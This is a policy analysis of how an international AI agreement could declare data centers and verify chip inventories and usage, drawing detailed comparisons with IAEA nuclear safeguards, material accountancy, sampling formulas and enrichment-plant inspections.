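Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed rules so far for declaring data centers. Each state would have to place every covered chip cluster in a facility declared to a new international body. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, as would one rack of Nvidia's GB200 system.

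The limit is meant to exclude private individuals. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 25 gigabits per second is much faster than a home internet connection. Even at half their top speed in a faster, low-precision number format, these chips would need about two years to reach the agreement's training limit.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the international body would have to approve each move. States could not split clusters to get below the limit.

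Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would also have to move them into larger monitored buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Data centers with more than 10,000 could generally stay where they are, under their present owners, with monitoring equipment added. If a state still had too many sites to monitor, the international body could demand further consolidation. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours.

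The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities where states choose to build them, and has no power to make a state merge two small stores into one. The proposal by Scher and colleagues needs such a power because its limit is so low. That power would also make declaration much more intrusive than it is under nuclear safeguards, since a university with three servers would have to send them to another site.

The draft's main text requires authorities to register every covered cluster within 120 days, which looks optimistic. An appendix has them register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest. The appendix's timetable is more believable, and under it every state's declaration would be incomplete for its first two years in the agreement.

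### Counting the sites

Pilz and Heim estimated the number of data centers in the world in 2023, giving ranges they thought had a 70 percent chance of containing the true figure. The table adds the number of H100s each size of site could power, based on their figure for the power a server uses.

| Power capacity | H100s it could run | Data centers worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 100 MW | More than 78,000 | 110–225 |
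| 10–100 MW | 7,800–78,000 | 225–1,100 |
| All above 0.1 MW | More than 78 | 10,000–30,000 |
| About 0.02 MW | 16 | No estimate |

Synergy Research Group, a market research company, counted 1,136 large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024. That is near the top of the 2023 range for sites above 10 megawatts, although Synergy defined size differently.

These counts are too high for an AI agreement because only a small fraction of the buildings contain a large AI cluster. They also leave out small sites that the draft by Scher and colleagues would cover, since 16 H100s draw only about 20 kilowatts, a fifth of the smallest size in the survey. Nobody has published a count of sites at that level. Based on a statistical curve fitted to known clusters, Scher and colleagues expect a relatively small number of facilities to hold the vast majority of chips,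 which is plausible but not yet confirmed by open sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalog of the largest AI data centers covers only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. The rest may be in large sites missing from the catalog or in many smaller ones.

The IAEA's list of sites is manageable. Baker counts about 700 facilities and 2,900 inspections a year, using figures for 2019 and 2020. The IAEA's 2024 total of over 1,300 sites is higher mainly because it includes locations outside facilities. The inspection workload has hardly grown. In 2025 inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

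That comes to a little over two visits per site each year. At the same rate, the 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts would need about 800 to 3,100 visits a year, no more than the IAEA makes now. All data centers above 0.1 megawatts would need 23,000 to 69,000.

### Would inspection cost about the same?

Baker claims that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than those of nuclear safeguards or roughly similar, meaning less than ten times as high. One part of the argument is a count of sites, which holds for large data centers. Another concerns the number of items that inspectors would have to examine. They would pick chips at random from the declared lists and check that each was present and unaltered. The number of chips to examine each year is

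n = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

where N is the number of chips in the world, M is the number a violator needs, p is the desired chance of catching at least one of them, and F is the number of rounds of checks per year. Baker assumes 2.5 billion chips, a violation that takes 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, and a 90 percent chance of detection. Inspectors would then examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 165,000 items, including seals.

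The result holds under stricter assumptions. With 20.2 million chips and a violation that uses only 320 of them for 90 days, inspectors would have to examine about 145,000 chips each quarter, or 580,000 a year. That is three and a half times the IAEA's figure, but still within Baker's margin. However, the formula leaves out travel. If the chips were spread over thousands of buildings, inspectors would have to visit nearly every building each quarter to examine a random sample of 145,000 chips. Consolidating the chips in fewer buildings would therefore save more work than improving the sampling method.

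Baker also compares the production lost to inspections. If nuclear plants lose two days a year, the loss is about 0.002 percent of world output. For AI the figure is 0.006 percent, on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that AI chips produce all of the world's output and that examining one chip stops a hundred others for a day. Baker warns that all of these numbers are extremely rough.

The claim's weakest assumption is that each chip contains a reliable mechanism that records or limits what it does, so that inspectors need only check that the mechanism is intact. Without such a mechanism, Scher and colleagues would require either that inspectors or monitoring equipment be at each site continuously or that the chips be switched off. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is enough to keep one inspector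 at each of 38 data centers every day of the year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, but a continuous presence at data centers would require an inspectorate many times the size of the IAEA's. The costs would be similar only if the list included only large sites and engineers had built chips with a reliable mechanism of this kind.

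### Tenants, foreign customers and soldiers

According to Pilz and Heim, around 40 percent of data centers are colocation sites, where one company owns the building and supplies the power, cooling and security, and tenants install their own hardware. Suppose forty tenants share a hall and each has one server with eight H100s. No tenant exceeds the limit of 16, but the hall contains 320, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days. The draft agreement counts chips in the same place as one set, so the hall would be declarable. It should be, because a rule based on tenants would let a violator avoid declaration by renting space under forty names.

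When several tenants share a data center, it is unclear who should file the declaration. The landlord knows how much power each tenant draws but may not know what equipment they have installed, and each tenant knows only about its own chips. A workable rule would require the landlord to declare the building and its tenants, and each tenant to declare its chips, so that inspectors could compare the declarations. Leases would also have to give inspectors a right of entry.

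A tenant may in turn rent its chips to customers who use them from abroad. Scher and colleagues would make the state where a chip is located responsible for it, just as a state is responsible for nuclear material on its territory. They would let customers from countries outside the agreement rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would be monitoring the chips anyway, though they mention a ban as an option. Assigning responsibility by location keeps the list of sites simple. But the host state might have trouble explaining a suspicious computation that a foreign customer had ordered, so operators would need to keep records of who used which chips.

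Military clusters are the most awkward case. The model safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. No state used the clause for decades. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, is now consulting the IAEA about such an arrangement, according to a statement by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

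A comparable exemption would do more damage in an AI agreement. Submarine fuel has to leave the reactor before anyone can make a bomb from it, but a military AI cluster could begin a forbidden training run without any change to its hardware. Scher and colleagues therefore keep military and intelligence clusters on the list but propose less intrusive inspections for them, with more automated equipment and fewer foreign visitors. They concede that unequal treatment might look unfair. The states with the most military computing would also have the most influence over the agreement's text, and in the nuclear case the five recognized weapon states kept their military sites entirely outside IAEA inspection.

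### Gaming cards

The claim that chips are everywhere is strongest for consumer graphics cards, which Nvidia sells by the million to gamers. These cards can also train AI models. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, has about a third of an H100's computing capacity as the draft agreement measures it, so a large internet café could have the 48 cards that would reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

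The draft doesn't make clear whether the café would count. It defines AI chips as those designed mainly for AI but says the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose, and it leaves the details to an annex. Including gaming cards in the annex would extend the register to cafés, animation studios and former cryptocurrency mines, but leaving them out would let a violator buy them in shops. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis, and Baker's cost estimate assumes they don't offer a loophole.

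In practice, gaming cards are a poor substitute for data center AI chips. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for an H100, and lacks the fast direct links that join data center chips, so a large model has to be split across many cards that communicate slowly. A violator with enough money would prefer the data center chips. A sensible annex might cover gaming cards only when someone assembles hundreds of them in one place, which would exempt nearly all gamers and most businesses.

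### One run over many small sites

In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites exchange their changes, average them and continue. *DiLoCo* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, matched ordinary training with eight groups of chips that exchanged 500 times less data, though its models were small.

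Others have since used such methods over the public internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token (fragment of text) used in training. In 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, while participants joined and left freely. The same rule gives nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the amount that Scher and colleagues would ban.

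This creates a serious gap in a list based on site size. Twenty sites with 16 H100s each could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days if they lost no efficiency, and none of them would look large enough to need declaring. Plutonium hidden at twenty sites would eventually have to be brought together to make a bomb, but the chips could complete the run without being moved.

Scher and colleagues anticipated this tactic by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so the twenty sites would be illegal. Inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected, and a few exchanges of data a day are much harder to notice than the traffic inside a data center. The limit on memory helps somewhat. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes can hold a full copy of a model with at most 80 billion weights.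 That rules out the simplest method, keeping a full copy at each site, for the largest models, but Covenant-72B would just fit. A violator could also split a larger model between sites, though training would be slower.

Scher and colleagues consider halving the limit to eight chips, but that would only force a violator to find forty sites. An agreement could do better by capping the total number of unmonitored chips in each country, as the IAEA caps exempt nuclear material, and requiring sellers to register every AI chip. Scher and colleagues decided against compulsory registration because they expect few chips to be left over once states have declared all their clusters. That reason is weaker now than it was in 2025 because distributed training has improved.

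### What data centers already report

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their location, owner, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use to a European database each year. That threshold corresponds to about 400 H100s, so the database should include most European sites that would matter for a large training run. But operators do not have to report how many AI chips they have, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but this requirement covers the model, not the data center where it was trained.

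The United States briefly came closer to requiring companies to declare their chips. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the Department of Commerce the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the permanent reporting rule. Under a separate export program from 2024, foreign data centers could apply for easier access to American chips if they disclosed their customers and security arrangements and accepted visits by US officials. The program resembles nuclear safeguards more than the other rules do, except that the inspectors come from the country selling the chips.

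Much of the remaining information is scattered among local offices. A large data center needs planning permission, a grid connection and, in the United States, usually an air-quality permit for its diesel generators. Epoch AI used such permits, along with company documents and satellite images, to confirm the details in its catalog. A government preparing its first declaration could start by collecting those files. They would give it a fairly good list of large buildings and their power supplies, but it would still have to ask the owners what chips were inside.

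## Counting material and counting chips

Once states have listed their data centers, inspectors have to verify that the listed chips are there. In nuclear accounting, the main difficulty is the form of the material rather than the number of items. Much of it is liquid, powder or gas, so inspectors can't count it and have to rely on measurements that are never exact. Chips can be counted, but the usual objection is that the world has far too many of them. Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million is about 120 times the number of items IAEA inspectors examine in a year.

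### The material balance

Material accountancy begins by dividing a state's nuclear industry into material balance areas. The IAEA defines one as a place, usually a plant or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can, when necessary, determine how much is inside. The agency draws the boundaries partly to make the measurements accurate. If a state asks, the agency may also draw a boundary around a single process step that contains a trade secret. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that step.

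From time to time, usually about once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring or counting everything in the area. Between inventories the operator keeps a book inventory, adding receipts to the last count and subtracting shipments. The gap between the books and the next count is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

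Receipts include plutonium that forms inside a reactor, and shipments include waste and accidental losses. Inspectors check the result by repeating some of the measurements. At a large plant, this can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, according to an IAEA article that Baker quotes.

The same formula works for a data center. Suppose a hall starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000 and ships out 8,000. The books show 104,000. If the operator can produce only 103,680, the MUF is 320 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A hall would make a natural balance area because chips enter and leave through a few doors. If it contained secret hardware, inspectors could count chips at the doors, just as they measure material going into and out of a secret process step in a nuclear plant.

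### Bulk material and countable items

In what the IAEA calls an item facility, the material stays in intact pieces, such as the fuel assemblies in a reactor or a storage site. Inspectors count the pieces, read their serial numbers and test some of them. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result means that something is wrong, even if it is only a bookkeeping mistake. A bulk handling facility, such as an enrichment plant, a fuel factory or a reprocessing plant, works with loose material. Some of it sticks to the pipes, some leaves with the waste, and every weighing and laboratory test has a small error, so the MUF is almost never exactly zero, even when nobody has taken anything.

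The expected error for a whole balance, expressed as a standard deviation, ranges from 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant to 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, a 1 percent error is about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, each of which might be enough for a bomb. If inspectors set their alarm to go off only 5 percent of the time when nothing is missing, they would have about a 6 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms. The loss would have to reach around 260 kilograms for that chance to rise to 95 percent.

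Closing the balance more often helps against a sudden theft. In one month the plant handles about 670 kilograms, and 1 percent of that is less than a significant quantity. But an operator could still take 700 grams a month, or 8.4 kilograms a year. If each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel over the year and leave about 23 kilograms uncertain, which is nearly three significant quantities. An error from a badly calibrated instrument repeats every month and doesn't cancel. Inspectors at plants like this can't rely on accounting alone, so they also use cameras and frequent or continuous inspections.

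A nuclear operator can hide a theft of material within the measurement error without falsifying the records, which is known as "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). This doesn't work in a data center, because chips are counted whole and an operator can't remove a small fraction of each one. To hide missing chips, the operator would have to falsify the records or put something else in the sockets.

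Records of broken chips would be the most tempting to falsify. A nuclear operator can exaggerate waste or accidental losses until the books balance, and the IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" when they are unverified. If 2 percent of the chips at a site with 100,000 failed each year, the operator would write off 2,000, more than six times the 320 in the example above. Scher and colleagues propose counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, which would keep operators from passing off working chips as broken.

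### How many chips inspectors would check

Because chips are separate items, inspectors can check a random sample, and the formula behind Baker's cost estimate gives its size. The formula follows from simple probability. Suppose the list contains N chips and M of them are missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − M/N. The chance that n such chips are all present is (1 − M/N)^n, so the chance p of finding at least one missing is

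p = 1 − (1 − M/N)^n

and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

It takes 32,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If that many chips are missing from a list of 20.2 million, inspectors need to sample about 1,450 for a 90 percent chance of detection. The IAEA uses a slightly different formula, which assumes that no item is picked twice, but the answer is almost exactly the same. Doubling the sample to 2,900 raises the chance to 99 percent.

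When only a small share of the chips is missing, the sample needed for a 90 percent chance of detection is close to 2.3 × N/M. The sample size therefore depends on the ratio of total chips to the number a violator needs, and doubling both would leave it unchanged. The table shows the sample needed in several cases. Its last two rows are Baker's estimate, which uses a formula adapted from the researcher Yonadav Shavit.

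| Chips listed | Chips missing | Checks for a 90 percent chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20.2 million | 32,000 | 1,450 |
| 20.2 million | 3,200 | 14,500 |
| 20.2 million | 320 | 145,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 100,000 | 58,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 10,000 | 580,000 |

Inspectors would have to repeat the sample as often as a violator could complete a violation, or every quarter for the 90-day runs in the first three rows. Checking for 32,000 missing chips would still take only about 5,800 checks a year, so the objection that chips are too numerous is wrong for violations of this size.

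The quarterly sample must grow as algorithms improve. At the central estimate of a sixfold gain each year, it rises from 1,450 chips to about 8,700 after one year and 52,000 after two. Differences between chips also add work. If each missing chip has two and a half times the capacity of an H100, a violator needs only 12,800 of them, and inspectors must check about 3,600. The IAEA sorts unlike items into groups, called strata, and samples each group separately. Data center inspectors could do the same and check a larger share of the most powerful chips.

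### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation holds only if the list is complete. An undeclared chip cannot be in the sample, so inspectors could check every listed chip and still learn nothing about undeclared ones.

The sample must also be random, and the operator must have no chance to prepare for it. Baker suggests that inspectors name serial numbers from the declared list and have the operator lead them to those chips. An operator who could not produce one might claim that it had just left for another site, so Baker would require chips to stay at each site for a minimum time. Nuclear operators can also cheat by "borrowing", in which two plants show inspectors the same material in turn. The IAEA counters this by inspecting both plants at nearly the same time, or by arriving at short notice on random dates after operators have filed their current figures. A truck can carry several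 hundred chips between cities overnight, so inspectors would need to visit a state's data centers at the same time or stop all shipments until they had finished.

Chip identities must be impossible to copy, and a recent export-control case suggests that serial-number labels don't meet that standard. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. According to prosecutors, the men helped smuggle servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who checked a sample of the serial numbers against the list would have found them all. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors examine labels for tampering,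 test whether the equipment works, and check the credentials of the people who show them around.

An electronic identity is harder to fake than a sticker. Some recent chips contain a secret key and can use it to sign a number the inspector has just made up, a process called attestation. Anyone can check the signature, but only the chip with that key can produce it. A cheat could still wire a replica to forward the number to the real chip in another country, so inspectors would have to disconnect the server from outside networks before the test.

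A worldwide sample also gives little information about a single state or site. If a state had 50,000 chips and 3,200 were missing, a worldwide sample of 1,450 would include three or four of that state's chips on average, which gives about a 21 percent chance of finding a gap. Inspectors would need to check 35 of the state's chips to raise that chance to 90 percent. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would need about 720 checks to have the same chance of detecting the loss of 320. The IAEA states its conclusions country by country, and an AI agency that did the same would need a separate sample for each country.

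Finally, the formula assumes that honest operators make no mistakes. If one record in a thousand were wrong, through a typing error or an unrecorded repair, a sample of 1,450 would usually turn up one or two missing chips even without a violation. That is close to the two or three expected if 32,000 chips had been stolen. Inspectors would have to investigate each missing chip, which might take longer than the sampling. A single missing chip would be strong evidence of cheating only if the chip list had fewer than one error in a thousand records.

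### Seals and cameras

An IAEA metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through the lid of a container. The agency has photographed the random pattern of scratches inside the cap, so a forger can't easily substitute a copy. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors can accept the earlier count. They use cameras for a similar purpose where people or machines need to move around the material.

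Seals and cameras reveal interference but don't prevent it. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras on about 8,000 spent fuel rods, expelled the inspectors, and later separated the plutonium. The IAEA knew of the interference within days but couldn't stop it. Secret diversion appears to be much rarer than open breaches like this one. Baker finds no case in which a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement tried to divert a significant quantity from an inspected facility, though Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. Counting probably deters theft from declared sites, but it may also lead governments to build secret ones.

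Seals would suit chips in storage, or chips that an agreement required to stay switched off, but they would suit a working data center less well. Inspectors can seal a reactor between refuelings, which may be 18 months apart, and not count the fuel inside until the operator next opens it. Technicians in a large data center often open server racks to replace failed parts, and each broken seal would require a new check.

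Cameras at the doors would interfere less. Baker proposes cameras in data centers, at chip storage sites and on the vehicles that carry chips between them. But a single AI chip fits in a backpack, so guards would have to X-ray or open bags. Radiation detectors at the gate of a nuclear plant can pick up nuclear material, but a switched-off chip emits no comparable radiation. A camera failure would matter less at a data center than at a plutonium plant, because inspectors could recheck the chips with a few hundred random samples. Remeasuring the plutonium in a plant is slow and leaves a large uncertainty.

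### Inventory reports and location checks

An inspector who asks for a particular chip needs a list to choose it from. Nuclear operators provide a physical inventory listing, which gives the type, form, quantity and location of all the material in a balance area. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI counterparts and proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report" as the counterpart to the physical inventory listing. The report would list the chips in a data center, along with other processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Operators would submit it confidentially, as states do with their nuclear declarations.

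Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it. The list should be easy to produce, since an operator needs much the same information to maintain and insure the equipment. American export law already requires a limited version of the report. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign data centers with the special approval introduced in 2024 must keep inventory logs and report to the US Department of Commerce twice a year. For other buyers, the department has records of the chips that companies exported to them but doesn't require inventory logs, so its records cover the receipts in the material balance but not the later shipments or the closing stock.

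Nvidia has begun to collect some of the missing information. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software confirms the identity and location of chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Reuters described the announcement as a step against smuggling. A year earlier, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) had described the location check as an update that customers could choose to install.

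The check relies on the time a message takes to travel, not on GPS, according to the technology site The Decoder. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond must come from within about 100 kilometers. Someone could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel any faster. Several servers in different places can narrow down the position.

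This could replace some sampling with a continuous check of every chip, but Fleet Intelligence now covers only a little over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count, and Nvidia has not said when the new requirement takes effect. Voltgrid News also reports that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighboring data centers. It adds that Nvidia supports the necessary attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Those generations are newer than the H100, so many of the chips that a first declaration would cover couldn't be checked this way. A well-resourced government might also fake a chip's location, perhaps by extracting its secret key and using the key in another machine.

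A location check can't find a chip that is switched off or packed in a crate, so Avellar and Grunewald would use it as the first of several layers. If a chip stopped replying or seemed to have moved, inspectors would follow up by video or in person. Video is cheaper, but AI can now generate a convincing tour of a data center that doesn't exist. They also propose telling a customer at short notice to send back particular chips. They rate this as highly effective, and it would let an agency sample remote sites without traveling to them. The customer couldn't use the chips in the meantime, which would be tolerable for a few chips but not for hundreds.

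### The first inventory

All of these methods compare the current stock with an earlier list, so an error in the first list carries over into every later balance. If a state hides 32,000 chips before the agreement starts, its declared opening stock, shipments and closing stock will still agree for years. Two cases from the early 1990s show that a first inventory can be hard to verify when the state already has a large nuclear program.

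South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. It had secretly built six bombs and taken them apart, which it admitted only in 1993. Inspectors used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, then compared the estimate with the declared stock. They found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. But enrichment is a bulk process, and years of measurement errors left some doubt about the total, even though South Africa had decided to give up its weapons and had opened its records to make that believable. The IAEA acknowledged that verifying a first inventory was inherently difficult in a country with a long nuclear history.

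North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, included about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so a laboratory can estimate when someone last purified it. The IAEA's samples pointed to several operations over several years, and the plutonium didn't match the waste that supposedly came from it. The inspectors could tell that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence estimated that it could be enough for one or two bombs. The two sites that North Korea refused to open in 1993 were thought to hold waste that would have shown how much was missing.

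Chips carry no chemical record of how many others came off the same production line, but their manufacturers keep records that could provide a better check than South Africa's plant logs. Nvidia could give inspectors the serial number of every data center chip it had sold. Inspectors would remove the numbers that states had declared and those of chips that owners could show they had destroyed. The remaining numbers would identify the chips that were unaccounted for, but inspectors would still have to find out who had them. Many chips reach their users through distributors and scattered small resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the paper trail of every chip.

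Without access to such records, outsiders can only estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named owning company. That leaves about 4.5 million, of which Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most of the 4.5 million are probably doing ordinary commercial work, and a company missing from Epoch AI's data might declare its chips willingly. But 4.5 million is 140 times the 32,000 chips in the earlier example. Even if 99 percent of them were declared honestly, the remaining 45,000 would be more than enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

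The worldwide total is also an estimate, so at this scale counting chips resembles measuring plutonium. A 1 percent error in 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, more than six times the number a violator would need. Inspectors could reduce that error with the manufacturers' own records, but those records would not always be independent. When a Chinese company makes chips for Chinese customers, both the production records and the declaration come from the country under inspection. Inspectors could compare those records with the factory's purchases of materials and memory, much as they compared South Africa's declaration with its plant logs. If the two did not match, inspectors would know that chips were missing and would then have to search for a hidden site.

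Chips made after an agreement begins are much easier to account for, because inspectors can follow each one from the factory to the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation. Very few companies besides TSMC are involved. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines and continuously monitoring the factory gates, so that a manufacturer can't understate its output. Inspectors would then match each shipment with a receipt, as the IAEA does when nuclear material moves between balance areas.

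If this tracking worked, a stock of chips hidden at the beginning could not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed because the owner could not secretly replace them. Hidden plutonium would last far longer, since plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Better algorithms, however, could more than make up for the failed chips. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years 32,000 hidden H100s could do what would have taken more than a million at the start. If a tenth of the hidden chips had failed by then, the rest could still match about a million.

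## Forbidden use of a declared site

A perfect count of a site's chips shows that they are still in the building, but not what they have been computing. If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, a site could pass every inventory and still break the ban. The fourth premise is that inspectors can check how a site uses its chips.

### Diversion and misuse

Facility misuse means using a declared site for a forbidden activity. Unlike diversion, it does not involve removing declared material or chips. According to the website Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA's most favorable conclusion about a state is that it found no sign of diversion, misuse, or undeclared material and activities.

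Material accountancy detects only some kinds of misuse. If the operator of an enrichment plant secretly enriches declared uranium to weapons grade and removes it, the next inventory will show that uranium-235 is missing. But if the operator feeds in undeclared uranium and removes everything that comes out, the declared balance stays correct. It also stays correct if the operator of a research reactor puts undeclared uranium beside the core, where neutrons turn some of it into plutonium.

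In all these cases, something physical still has to enter or leave the site. A forbidden training run, by contrast, needs only electricity and data once the chips are installed, and its product is a file. For a government with a large declared site, misuse would also be easier than diversion, because diverted chips would need a new building with the power, cooling and fast network that the declared site already has.

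### The general-purpose objection

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for nuclear rules to serve as a model. They give three reasons.

AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear fission. The most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and many of its military uses, such as decision-support tools, are not weapons. Anyone can download and modify many advanced models.

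Their second reason is that nobody can reliably keep others from getting the inputs to AI. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which few suppliers have. The nearest AI equivalent is the chip, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China despite export controls. Horowitz and Kahn expect the dominance of a few chip companies to be temporary. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips, and companies have commercial reasons to spread their trained models.

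Finally, they argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, like that of engines or electricity. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

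Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel and conclude that a cartel can't control AI. They would rather build on standards organizations and existing regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

The argument about inputs is strong against a plan to keep chips away from other countries but weaker against inspection, which applies to countries that already have the technology. Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands, for example, all enrich uranium under safeguards. Better algorithms do weaken inspection, because they shrink the quantity that inspectors must look for. AI's value rises gradually with scale, which makes a legal limit harder to choose, but missing one slightly oversized training run would usually matter less than missing one bomb. The regulators that Horowitz and Kahn prefer also check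 compliance. The Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories, and the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee air safety.

Generality is the most serious of the three for facility misuse. Thousands of chips running at full power are not suspicious in themselves, because a hospital, a bank or a search engine might be using them. But nuclear inspectors have faced a narrower form of this problem for decades at enrichment plants, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons uranium.

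### How inspectors watch an enrichment plant

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving more uranium-235 near the center. Each machine separates the two only a little, so operators pipe many together in a cascade. They can enrich the uranium further by changing the piping or feeding the product through again. Enriching uranium to 5 percent uranium-235 takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to make it weapons-grade.

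Operators also treat their centrifuge designs as secrets. In the early 1980s, six countries involved in centrifuge enrichment worked out a compromise with the inspectorates. Several times a year, inspectors may ask to enter a cascade hall without advance notice, and the operator must admit them within two hours, which is too little time to restore altered piping and remove the evidence. Inspectors follow an agreed route and look for changed pipes or extra equipment for adding and withdrawing uranium, but they don't look inside the centrifuges.

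In the 1990s the IAEA added environmental sampling. Small amounts of uranium gas leak from enrichment equipment and react with moisture in the air, leaving particles too small to see. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the proportion of uranium-235 in individual particles. A particle enriched far above the declared level proves that someone enriched uranium that far, though not always at that plant. The highly enriched particles found in Iran in 2003 came largely from contaminated equipment bought abroad.

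Laboratory results take weeks, so the IAEA also uses online enrichment monitors. These instruments sit on a pipe and count the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits. They also measure the pressure and temperature of the gas, which give its density:

enrichment ∝ gamma rays from the gas ÷ density of the gas

If the count rises but the density doesn't, the gas contains a larger share of uranium-235. Inspectors can therefore detect a change in enrichment without stopping the plant or learning how its centrifuges work.

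### Particles at Fordow

Inspectors used these methods in 2023 at Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant. According to the Associated Press' *UN report*, they found on 21 January that two cascades of advanced centrifuges were configured in a way "substantially different" from what Iran had declared. They took environmental samples the next day. Iran had declared that the cascades enriched uranium to no more than 60 percent, but the samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, not far below the 90 percent typical of weapons.

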